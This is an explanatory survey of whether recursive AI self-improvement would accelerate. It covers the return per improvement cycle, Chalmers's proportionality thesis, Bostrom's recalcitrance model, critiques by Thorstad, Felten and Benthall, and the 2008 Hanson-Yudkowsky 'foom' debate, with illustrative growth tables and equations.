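# Returns per improvement cycle: when AI self-improvement becomes explosive

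## What a return per improvement cycle is

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, or a better successor, which then does the same. Parts of this process already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of this kind of feedback, lists cases in which AI found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code of newer AI systems. Progress from recursive self-improvement may accelerate, hold a steady pace or stop after a few gains. The outcome depends on the return per improvement cycle, which is how much one round of improvement adds to the next, given that the next gain may be harder to find.

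### Good's inference and its missing step

The classic argument for acceleration comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

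In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the reasoning as follows. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best one humans can design. If humans designed this first machine, it is no better than their best, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs and to each one after that. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

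But a sequence can keep rising without ever passing a fixed limit. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, its successor 110, the next 115 and the next 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs one better than itself, but none reaches 120. The argument as stated implies that each machine is better than the last, but not by how much. Chalmers addresses the size of the gains with a further assumption, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence yields at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

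*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint, quoting Good's "unquestionably" as an example of assuming that automating AI research is enough to cause an explosion. In the paper's models, automation may not lead to an explosion, either because ideas become harder to find or because the loop runs short of something AI does not supply, such as human judgement, data or computing power.

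### Cycles, gains and effort

An improvement cycle runs from a system's work on an improvement to the point where the improved system takes over that work. If an AI system speeds up a customer-service program and the program never touches AI research, no cycle has taken place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says the defining feature is that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. It adds that a growing share of AI labour in research does not by itself show that they do. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, used it to mean improvement in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks.

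The "self" in self-improvement can be broader than a single program rewriting its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, for any improvement process that feeds back into itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the AI models and the researchers, laboratories, computers and test procedures that turn one generation of models into the next. Under this definition, a company full of human engineers can be a recursively improving system.

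Generation time is how long one cycle takes, and it depends on which part of the system is being improved. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives generation times of seconds for redesigning the harness (the code around a language model that handles its prompts, tools and memory), months for finding a better way to pretrain a model on large amounts of text, and decades for developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips.

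The capability gain is how much the system's score on a chosen measure changes over a cycle. Effort is the hours of human work, computation, money, or some mixture of these used to produce that gain. A return per cycle can mean either the whole gain or the gain divided by the effort, and the two can move in opposite directions.

Economic analyses of AI self-improvement often use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If one percent more researchers produce half a percent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. An elasticity of one means output rises in proportion to the input, and anything above one means output rises faster than that.

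### Three shapes of growth

A hypothetical AI system has a capability score of 100 and rebuilds itself every six months. Its first rebuild adds 10 points. Later gains depend on the rule that links the system's score to its next gain. Under a fixed-gain rule, each rebuild adds 10 points whatever the score. Under a fixed-percentage rule, each rebuild adds 10 percent of the current score. Under a rising-percentage rule, the percentage grows with the score, so a system at 100 gains 10 percent and a system at 200 gains 20 percent.

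| Cycles completed | Fixed gain | Fixed percentage | Rising percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 122 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 180 |
| 8 | 180 | 214 | 324 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 613 |

A fixed gain of 10 points per cycle produces linear growth. Those 10 points are a shrinking fraction of what the system already has, falling to about 5 percent by the tenth cycle. A fixed increase of 10 percent produces exponential growth, with more points added each cycle. A rising percentage produces faster-than-exponential growth, with the tenth cycle adding 43 percent. After two cycles, or one year, the three versions are within two points of one another, too close to tell apart on any realistic measure of AI capability.

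Elasticity expresses the same contrast in a single number. If the score doubles from 100 to 200, the next gain stays at 10 points under the fixed-gain rule, doubles to 20 under the fixed-percentage rule and quadruples to 40 under the rising-percentage rule. The elasticity of the gain with respect to capability is therefore zero, one and two respectively. In this toy example, exponential growth is the borderline case, with an elasticity of exactly one.

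So far the toy model has ignored effort. Suppose that the fixed-percentage system needs 100 hours of research for its first rebuild and 20 percent more for each rebuild after that. The tenth rebuild adds nearly 24 points and takes 516 hours. The gain per cycle has more than doubled since the first rebuild, while the gain per hour has fallen by more than half. Whether this counts as a healthy feedback loop depends on who worked the extra hours. If the company hired people to do it, the exponential curve depends on outside labor, and a hiring freeze would flatten it. The curve can continue without new hires if the improved system did the extra work.

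Explosive improvement, also called self-sustaining acceleration, is growth whose proportional rate keeps rising because of the feedback alone, with outside inputs held fixed. The system with rising percentage gains qualifies as long as no one is adding staff or computers.

The table counts cycles, but growth in calendar time also depends on how long each cycle takes. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each machine is smarter than the last, from a speed explosion, in which each machine is faster, and notes that either could happen without the other. He then combines them in an example where each machine needs two years of work, measured at its own pace, to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The first cycle takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which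 time infinitely many generations have passed and both speed and intelligence have exceeded any finite level. The intelligence gain per cycle stays at 10 percent, as in the table's middle case, so intelligence grows without limit in four years only because the cycles get shorter.

Chalmers's example is a finite-time singularity, in which capability goes to infinity by a definite date. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop any such process before it reached infinity. Improvement can be explosive without a singularity. If the rising-percentage system's cycles stay at six months, for example, its capability is finite on every date, because it has completed only finitely many cycles, each with a finite gain.

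### Three claims that often pass for one

"AI is improving itself" can mean that AI contributes to its own improvement, that AI has fully automated that work, or that progress is accelerating with no growth in outside inputs. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the three in a table of definitions at the start of their paper.

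The weakest term is "feedback loop", which applies whenever a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies arguably have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time. So the claim that AI contributes to its own improvement is true but not very informative.

Full automation requires much more. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. They distinguish this ability from its use, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in research jobs that AI could do.

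In their table, self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in exogenous inputs, meaning those from outside the loop, such as human labour and the computing power used for training. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is much stricter than Good's or Chalmers's use of the phrase.

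People use "recursive self-improvement" for several of these ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic apply it to a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The broader usage is more convenient here because it leaves open how fast the process goes.

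AI can contribute heavily to AI research without causing self-sustaining acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is roughly the present situation. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They roughly estimate that each extra point has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. In their model, self-sustaining acceleration requires 15 percent. They stress that the inputs are very uncertain and that the return has been rising. The estimate is therefore more useful for illustrating the difference between a heavy contribution and self-sustaining acceleration than as reassurance.

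Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that if automated researchers simply worked ten times as fast as human ones, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace. This could be dangerous, but progress would follow the same curve as before, compressed into a tenth of the time. Acceleration also does not require full automation. The definition holds human labour fixed but does not require removing it, so a research team of constant size working with ever better AI tools could in principle meet the condition.

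Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. A company can move fast because it keeps buying computers and hiring staff, while a loop that has only just begun to amplify itself may do so too slowly for anyone to notice. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Attributing any acceleration to the feedback loop therefore requires first accounting for the growth in these outside inputs.

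### Where to draw the line

Explosive improvement is thus a narrow category within recursive improvement. Does the difference depend on the gain per cycle, the gain per unit of effort, or something else?

Good is most naturally read as measuring the gain per cycle, which is how much each machine improves on its designer. As the hiring example shows, though, larger gains may only reflect larger budgets. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) measures work instead. Under its criterion, a system improves itself recursively only if each successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger improvement with the same resources. Improvements of a constant size can't meet this criterion forever, because a task that takes 1,000 steps can be shortened at most 999 times. A longer run of recursive gains therefore requires the improvements to grow or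 the system to receive more information about the task.

Sunehag points out that, under this measure, progress can speed up in calendar time even while each advance takes more work than the last, provided that the available work grows faster still. The result can also depend on whose work is counted. When AI agents take over coding and experiments, the computation behind each improvement may rise while the human effort falls, so the same laboratory looks less efficient when measured by computation and more efficient when measured by human effort.

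Burtsev's model divides the strength of the feedback from better AI to more productive research by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Amplification begins when this ratio passes one, whatever the level of capability at that point. Even then, the length of the development cycle limits how fast the amplification can go, however much research a company packs into each cycle.

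## Philosophical arguments about proportionality and resistance to improvement

Philosophers discussed the intelligence explosion before anyone could measure a ratio like Burtsev's, so they relied on general arguments about how large the return per cycle should be. Chalmers asked whether a more intelligent designer can make proportionally more intelligent designs. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked how hard a system is to improve as it gets smarter. Some of their critics grant that machines may one day improve themselves and dispute only the size of the gains.

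### Where proportionality enters the argument

Chalmers defines three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
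3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also limits each premise to cases where nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. War, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them.

Premises 1 and 2 need no feedback loop. For premise 1, Chalmers argues that engineers could copy the workings of a brain or imitate the evolutionary process that produced one. For premise 2, he observes that programmers can usually improve a program or learning algorithm once it works, and one modest improvement on human-level AI is enough to satisfy the premise.

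Premise 3 introduces the recursion. If the first AI+ exceeds its creator by a margin δ, Chalmers needs every later machine to exceed its own creator by at least δ as well. That follows only if a significantly more intelligent machine can create something significantly more intelligent than its predecessor could have created. Chalmers calls this assumption, the proportionality thesis, the most crucial one in the argument.

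The margin can be a difference, which guarantees only a fixed gain per generation, or a ratio, which guarantees a fixed percentage gain. Chalmers favours the ratio, since intelligence that grows by a fixed ratio must eventually reach any chosen multiple of the human level. At 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers points out that the thesis therefore only has to hold for one class of machines, for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

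Exact proportionality leads to explosive improvement only if the cycles also get shorter. Chalmers bases the "soon after" in premise 3 on the separate assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

### When the gains halve

Chalmers thinks an opponent's most promising move is to deny the proportionality thesis. In his example, a 10 percent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers would then be only 5 percent better at design, which contradicts the thesis.

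The gains multiply as 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 and so on. Intelligence is 15.5 percent above its starting point after two cycles, 18.4 percent after three and 19.9 percent after four. The total gain approaches a limit of about 21 percent, and nearly half of it comes from the first cycle.

That ceiling depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain were 10 percent divided by the cycle number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on), the gains would also shrink towards zero, but growth would have no ceiling. Doubling the starting level would still take about 620 cycles. Both series have diminishing returns and match for the first two cycles, so diminishing returns alone do not establish that growth stops.

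The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases could reach a limit. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the original paper, Chalmers answered that the argument already stipulates a minimum gain of δ in every generation. That is correct, but it leaves open whether real machines would gain that much. Chalmers agreed that this was "the key issue" and expressed "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on it.

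In his short case for the thesis, Chalmers expects a 10 percent improvement in intellectual ability to produce breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10 percent. His evidence is the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

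The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this example. It considers only one moment, the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it is unclear whether his machines could design anything.

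Chalmers has a partial answer to the charge of conflating the two. His argument doesn't need intelligence if some other ability, such as programming, amplifies itself and improves other important abilities along with it. This fixes the logic, but the evidence is still missing, since Turing's computer was no better at programming than Turing was. The objection that the example is only local is harder to answer, because Chalmers needs proportionality to hold for dozens of generations, and one early success is little evidence that it would still hold in the fortieth.

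An audience member at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody that illustrates the same difficulty. A "superteacher", trained to surpass all existing teachers, could train even better teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not make pupils 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. Machine design may well be different, but Good's reasoning has the same form in both cases, so accepting it for machines but not for teachers requires some fact about machines.

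As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if intelligence gains run out, machines could become much faster and more numerous. A being that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did over five years would far surpass any human institution, whatever the being's intelligence score. This fallback drops the proportionality thesis for intelligence but keeps much of what made the conclusion alarming.

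### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom works with a rate of growth instead of a series of generations:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is intelligence, t is time, and O is optimization power, meaning design effort weighted by its quality. R is recalcitrance, the optimization power needed to add one unit of intelligence. The equation is true by definition, so any prediction has to come from how O and R change as I rises.

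Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works through the simplest cases. Let the system contribute effort αI, in proportion to its own intelligence, and let outside researchers contribute a constant β. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

Intelligence grows linearly if the system contributes nothing to its own improvement. If there are no outside researchers, it grows exponentially, as I(t) = I₀e^(αt/k), where I₀ is the starting level. Doubling k doubles the time intelligence takes to double. Benthall calls this exponential case the intelligence explosion, although its proportional growth rate stays constant. This case is the continuous counterpart of exact proportionality in Chalmers's argument.

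Bostrom gets a rising rate by letting recalcitrance fall. In a passage quoted by Thorstad, Bostrom supposes that a roughly constant design effort has been doubling a system's capability every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capability as the one before for the same effort, so the effort per unit halves each time. This makes R proportional to 1/I.

Now let the system join in. Set its intelligence at 1 and suppose that its own effort equals that of the outside researchers, then grows in proportion to its intelligence. The equation becomes

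dI/dt = c × (1 + I) × I

where c is the growth rate that gives one doubling every 18 months. The solution, with t in months, is I(t) = 1 / (2^(1 − t/18) − 1). The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the next 4.7 and the one after that 2.7. Intelligence passes a thousand times its starting level shortly before month 18 and becomes infinite at month 18, matching the figures Thorstad gives for Bostrom's model. Effort and ease of improvement both rise with intelligence, and their product produces the finite-time singularity.

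### Reasons to expect low recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, lists several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A project could multiply its hardware by buying more. A system that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the internet. A single insight might be all that is missing. If engineers first reached human-level AI by emulating a brain, they could switch from slow scanning work to editing software.

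Bostrom also expects optimization power to rise. Success would attract money and researchers, and after a point he calls the crossover, the system would do most of the work of improving itself. From there, his argument resembles Yudkowsky's about reinvesting cognitive gains.

The guide's notes and comments raise a good objection to the hardware and reading examples. Both are one-off gains that developers would probably have used up on the way to human-level AI. Language models support this, since companies train them on huge amounts of internet text well before the models can do independent research. Bostrom could reply that a one-off gain matters if it carries a system past the crossover. That is possible, but the argument then needs an estimate of where the crossover lies.

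The guide illustrates how far off the assumption of proportionality can be. Suppose Google made its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spent half a percent of their working time searching. The improvement would save 0.05 percent of their time, so Google's next improvements would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. The gain is small because, although the search engine contributes to Google's research, nearly all of the effort comes from elsewhere.

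Thorstad accepts that emulation, wider reading and more hardware could improve AI, but sees no evidence that they would do so quickly enough and for long enough to produce an explosion. The suggestion that a single insight could be decisive seems to him little more than a restatement of the hope that an explosion will happen. These criticisms allow for a burst of fast progress but remove Bostrom's grounds for thinking that it would continue.

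### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's own first argument is that a long period of exponential or faster growth is unusual, so a claim that one will occur should start with a low probability and require strong evidence. His cautionary example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth had population reaching infinity by 2026, but projections from 2019 had it levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

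In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord suggests the more modest standard that a hyperbolic model succeeds if it describes a substantial stretch of growth better than equally simple alternatives, even if something unmodelled takes over later. Few people who use such models expect anything to become infinite. If AI improved by many orders of magnitude before reaching a plateau, the model could still be right about most of the increase. Thorstad's burden of proof therefore applies most strongly to claims of growth all the way to superintelligence. It is a reason for low confidence in acceleration, but it is not evidence against limited acceleration.

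Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find, and he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy catches go first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised agricultural research spending by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI will not remove it.

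The best reply is that, even if all of this is true, progress also depends on how quickly the number of researchers grows. Ord explains how recent models combine this growth with the rising difficulty of research. They calculate the amount of AI labour as the available computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it, so each gain in efficiency also enlarges the research workforce. A larger and more capable workforce can make more discoveries even as each one becomes harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The dispute therefore depends on the measured size of the two effects, and pointing out that research gets harder cannot settle it.

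Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find leaves room for some acceleration. He grants that early research often has constant or increasing returns, and that falling productivity may be no serious obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He objects to claims of growth through many orders of magnitude. His points about bottlenecks and physical limits also apply to growth on that scale, since progress could speed up for years before either stopped it.

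The semiconductor figures also bear on Bostrom's argument about falling recalcitrance. Thorstad says that Bostrom misreads them, because the effort behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, was far from constant. He is right about the effort, but recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense, the effort needed per added unit of capacity, still fell steeply. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied capacity more than two million times. The number of units added each year rose by about the same factor, while effort per doubling rose only eighteen-fold, so the effort per added unit fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. That fall would have been steep enough to give faster-than-exponential growth if chips had supplied their own research effort in proportion to their capacity.

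Thorstad's other correction weakens Bostrom's argument more. The argument assumes that intelligence doubled along with hardware, which Thorstad denies. If each doubling of hardware instead added a fixed amount of intelligence, then intelligence rose at a steady pace while research effort rose eighteen-fold, so recalcitrance increased.

### Linear gains from exponential inputs

Thorstad cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, a result intended to look absurd.

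If this relationship holds from the start of self-improvement, exponentially growing hardware would yield only a constant gain each year, and progress would never accelerate, even briefly. One reply is that hardware is only one input to research. A system that also improves its algorithms, or runs many copies of itself at once, could progress faster than its hardware alone would suggest. But Thorstad can fairly ask for a measure by which intelligence has actually grown exponentially.

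The computer scientist Ed Felten had raised similar doubts in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, part of a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He began by dismissing growth faster than exponential because almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows that way. World population is a counterexample. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size over the last million years.

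Felten's next post for Princeton CITP contains a stronger argument, which uses computer chess. The standard measure of chess skill is the Elo rating, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should collect 64 percent of the points between them. The ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar rate. Felten asks what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess. Each multiplication of a machine's intelligence would then add only a fixed amount to its design performance, so intelligence would grow in proportion to its own logarithm:

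dI/dt ∝ log I

After a long time T, intelligence is then roughly T log T, because the slope of that function, log T + 1, is close to the logarithm of T log T. Growth is therefore only slightly faster than linear. In Bostrom's terms, effort rises in proportion to intelligence, but recalcitrance rises almost as fast.

Benthall considers a slightly harsher case in which recalcitrance eventually rises in full proportion to intelligence, perhaps because a system makes the easy improvements first. Effort and difficulty then cancel out, so intelligence grows linearly. Benthall also says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. That is too strong, because according to the reading-group guide, Bostrom expects diminishing returns for several routes, including emulation in the long run.

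The table below compares the four rules for a system whose effort is proportional to its intelligence. Under each rule, the system starts with an intelligence of 1 and initially gains one unit a year. The logarithmic rule here is 1 + log I, so that it starts at the same pace as the others.

| How recalcitrance changes | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
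| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Stays constant | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Rises almost as fast as I (Felten) | 3.8 | 23 | 149 |
| Rises in proportion to I (Benthall) | 9 | 99 | 999 |

Felten's system adds more units every year, so it accelerates in absolute terms. But its proportional growth rate begins to fall almost at once, and the system never becomes explosive by that measure. Felten's argument therefore challenges the beginning of an intelligence explosion as well as its continuation.

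Readers objected that the straight line came from Felten's choice of scale. In his reply, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that exponentiating Elo ratings gives a scale that makes exactly the same predictions about games, and that chess programs have improved exponentially on it. He still considered ordinary Elo the natural measure, because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI and divide players into classes that are each 200 points wide.

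The choice of scale matters even more for the growth formula than for the chess graph. Exponentiating T log T gives T to the power T, which outgrows every exponential. The same machines, built on the same dates, would then make slightly faster than linear progress on one scale and explosive progress on the other. We can't use the conventions of chess clubs to decide which description is more useful for AI research. We would need to know what an extra rating point enables a machine to do. Chalmers's argument has the same weakness. He acknowledges that if it works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one, and he asks for a measure that fits the intuitive idea of intelligence.

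Chess is also an imperfect analogy because chess programs do not design better chess programs. The graph shows how skill responded to inputs that people supplied. Felten acknowledges that nobody can be sure that machine design behaves similarly, but he finds it very plausible because he has studied complexity theory, which examines how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He concludes that an explosion is doubtful enough to put the burden of proof on those who predict one. That is a fair answer to Good's "unquestionably", but it falls well short of showing that growth would be logarithmic.

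Felten also argues that chess has a ceiling on any scale. If a program makes a mistake on 1 percent of its moves and a game lasts fifty moves, it plays about half its games perfectly. It should then score at least 25 percent against a perfect opponent, which puts the opponent no more than 200 Elo points above it. One estimate put perfect play at about 3600 when the best programs were rated 3400 to 3500 and gaining about 50 points a year.

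Benthall looks for similar ceilings in prediction, an ability that any self-improving system would need. Once a system calculates perfectly and runs as fast as its hardware allows, it needs better data from the outside world to predict better. These ceilings rule out endless self-improvement by rewriting software, but a system that starts far below them could still accelerate rapidly. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that evolution stopped near the upper limit of intelligence. If he is right, a system that started at the human level could improve a great deal before a ceiling slowed it down.

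## The 2008 debate over returns on cognitive reinvestment

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing in blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. They called this "foom", after the sound of something catching fire. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

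Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected AI to speed up growth enormously. Hanson thought the whole economy would speed up together, as many companies sold and copied one another's innovations. Yudkowsky thought a single project might reinvest its gains in itself fast enough to outpace everyone else. They disagreed about how the return a system gets from its own improvements compares with the return it gets from other people's.

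### Why Engelbart did not take over the world

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. Toolmakers use tools, so tools often help improve one another, and UberTool has found an unusually promising set of tools that do this. It plans to keep its improvements secret and use them to make still better tools, until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

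The closest real case Hanson knew was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that the plan would have succeeded even if the team had seen modern software. He argued that a useful tool takes a few key ideas plus "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

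Yudkowsky replied that too little of the gain went into making further gains. A computer might make a researcher 10 percent better at some problems, but a computer mouse could not design a better one, so people still had to do most of the work. He added that the outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson thought 10 percent was implausibly low, especially for people whose job was making computer tools, but neither of them had measured the gain.

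Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads tend to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and small when information leaks or competitors share standards. He thought information leaks explained why farming and industry had spread with much smaller gaps between winners and losers than early life had. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

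### The atomic pile

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a cascade as a chain in which one change makes the next possible, as when farming led to trade, trade to debt records, and debt records to writing. A cycle is a more regular chain, in which each output becomes the input to another round of the same process. An insight, such as calculus, makes a range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky added a fourth concept, recursion, in which a system rewrites its own thinking procedures and so changes how well it can make further changes.

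His example of a cycle is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. A chain of fissions dies out if k is below one, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above one. Fermi calculated that his pile would pass this threshold between its 56th and 57th layers. With the last control rod far enough out, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold. If k had been 0.9994, the count would have levelled off, although the pile would have looked nearly the same.

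In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky adds that about 0.6 percent of the pile's neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as these delayed neutrons arrived. If the neutrons released immediately had given a k of 1.0006 by themselves, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 generations in both cases, so the return per generation is the same and only the generation time differs. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that must wait for new chip factories would resemble the actual pile, and one that can rewrite its own code would resemble the faster, hypothetical one.

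Yudkowsky himself points out the obvious weakness in the comparison. Neutrons can split one uranium atom after another in the same way, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. For an AI, k could only be an average over improvements of very different kinds. Growth also depends on how much each improvement adds to the system's capability. If every improvement leads to slightly more than one other, growth eventually becomes exponential when each adds a fixed number of points, but when each adds a fixed percentage, the proportional growth rate keeps rising and the improvement is explosive.

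A reader of the 2008 post also objected that Fermi had a theory he could use to predict which layer would matter, while Yudkowsky had nothing comparable. Another reader answered that Hanson's figures came from a rough line through a handful of historical events. The first reader was right, because the analogy contains no way to calculate k for a mind. I think the second was right too.

Yudkowsky's own examples show that software can improve itself and still have a k below one. An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster. Suppose such a compiler processes its own code, becomes 20 percent faster and uses the saved time to look for more speedups. It might then be 24 percent faster than the original, then 24.8 percent, and never more than 25 percent. Each gain leads to another one-fifth as large, so k is 0.2. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote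 around 1980, could rewrite its rules for rewriting rules. It became champion at a war game but eventually ran out of useful changes, even though Lenat had helped by pruning its rules.

### Stall or explode

Yudkowsky's boldest claim in 2008 was that a system feeding its improvements back into itself should either stall or improve explosively. He thought it very unlikely that returns would diminish at exactly the rate needed for progress at a pace people could follow.

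The mathematics does not support this as a general rule. Let a system's intelligence I grow at a rate that depends on a power of its current level:

dI/dt = I^p

The system grows exponentially when p is one and reaches a finite-time singularity when p is higher. For any p between zero and one, it keeps improving without stalling or exploding. When p is one-half, for example, a system that starts at 1 follows I(t) = (1 + t/2)², which gives 36 after ten years and 2,601 after a hundred.

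Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he meant human timescales. Possible speeds of self-improvement span many orders of magnitude, so a given system would probably improve far too slowly or far too fast to match them. This version is more plausible, but it treats the speed as random. People write the early versions of an AI, buy its computers and run its experiments, so the process starts out at a human pace.

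### Economic growth and the sharing of content

Hanson preferred to extrapolate from long-run growth. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he described growth as steady except for perhaps four jumps to a faster rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the pattern held, the next transition would last a few years at most, and the economy would then take between a week and a month to double. His favoured mechanism was the emulation of scanned human brains, which would let companies turn computers directly into skilled workers.

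Hanson called this an outside view, meaning a forecast based on similar past cases that ignores the details of the present case. Psychologists have found that such forecasts are often more accurate than the plans of people who know a project well. Yudkowsky objected that everyone picks different past cases. Hanson chose farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and one online commenter chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true.

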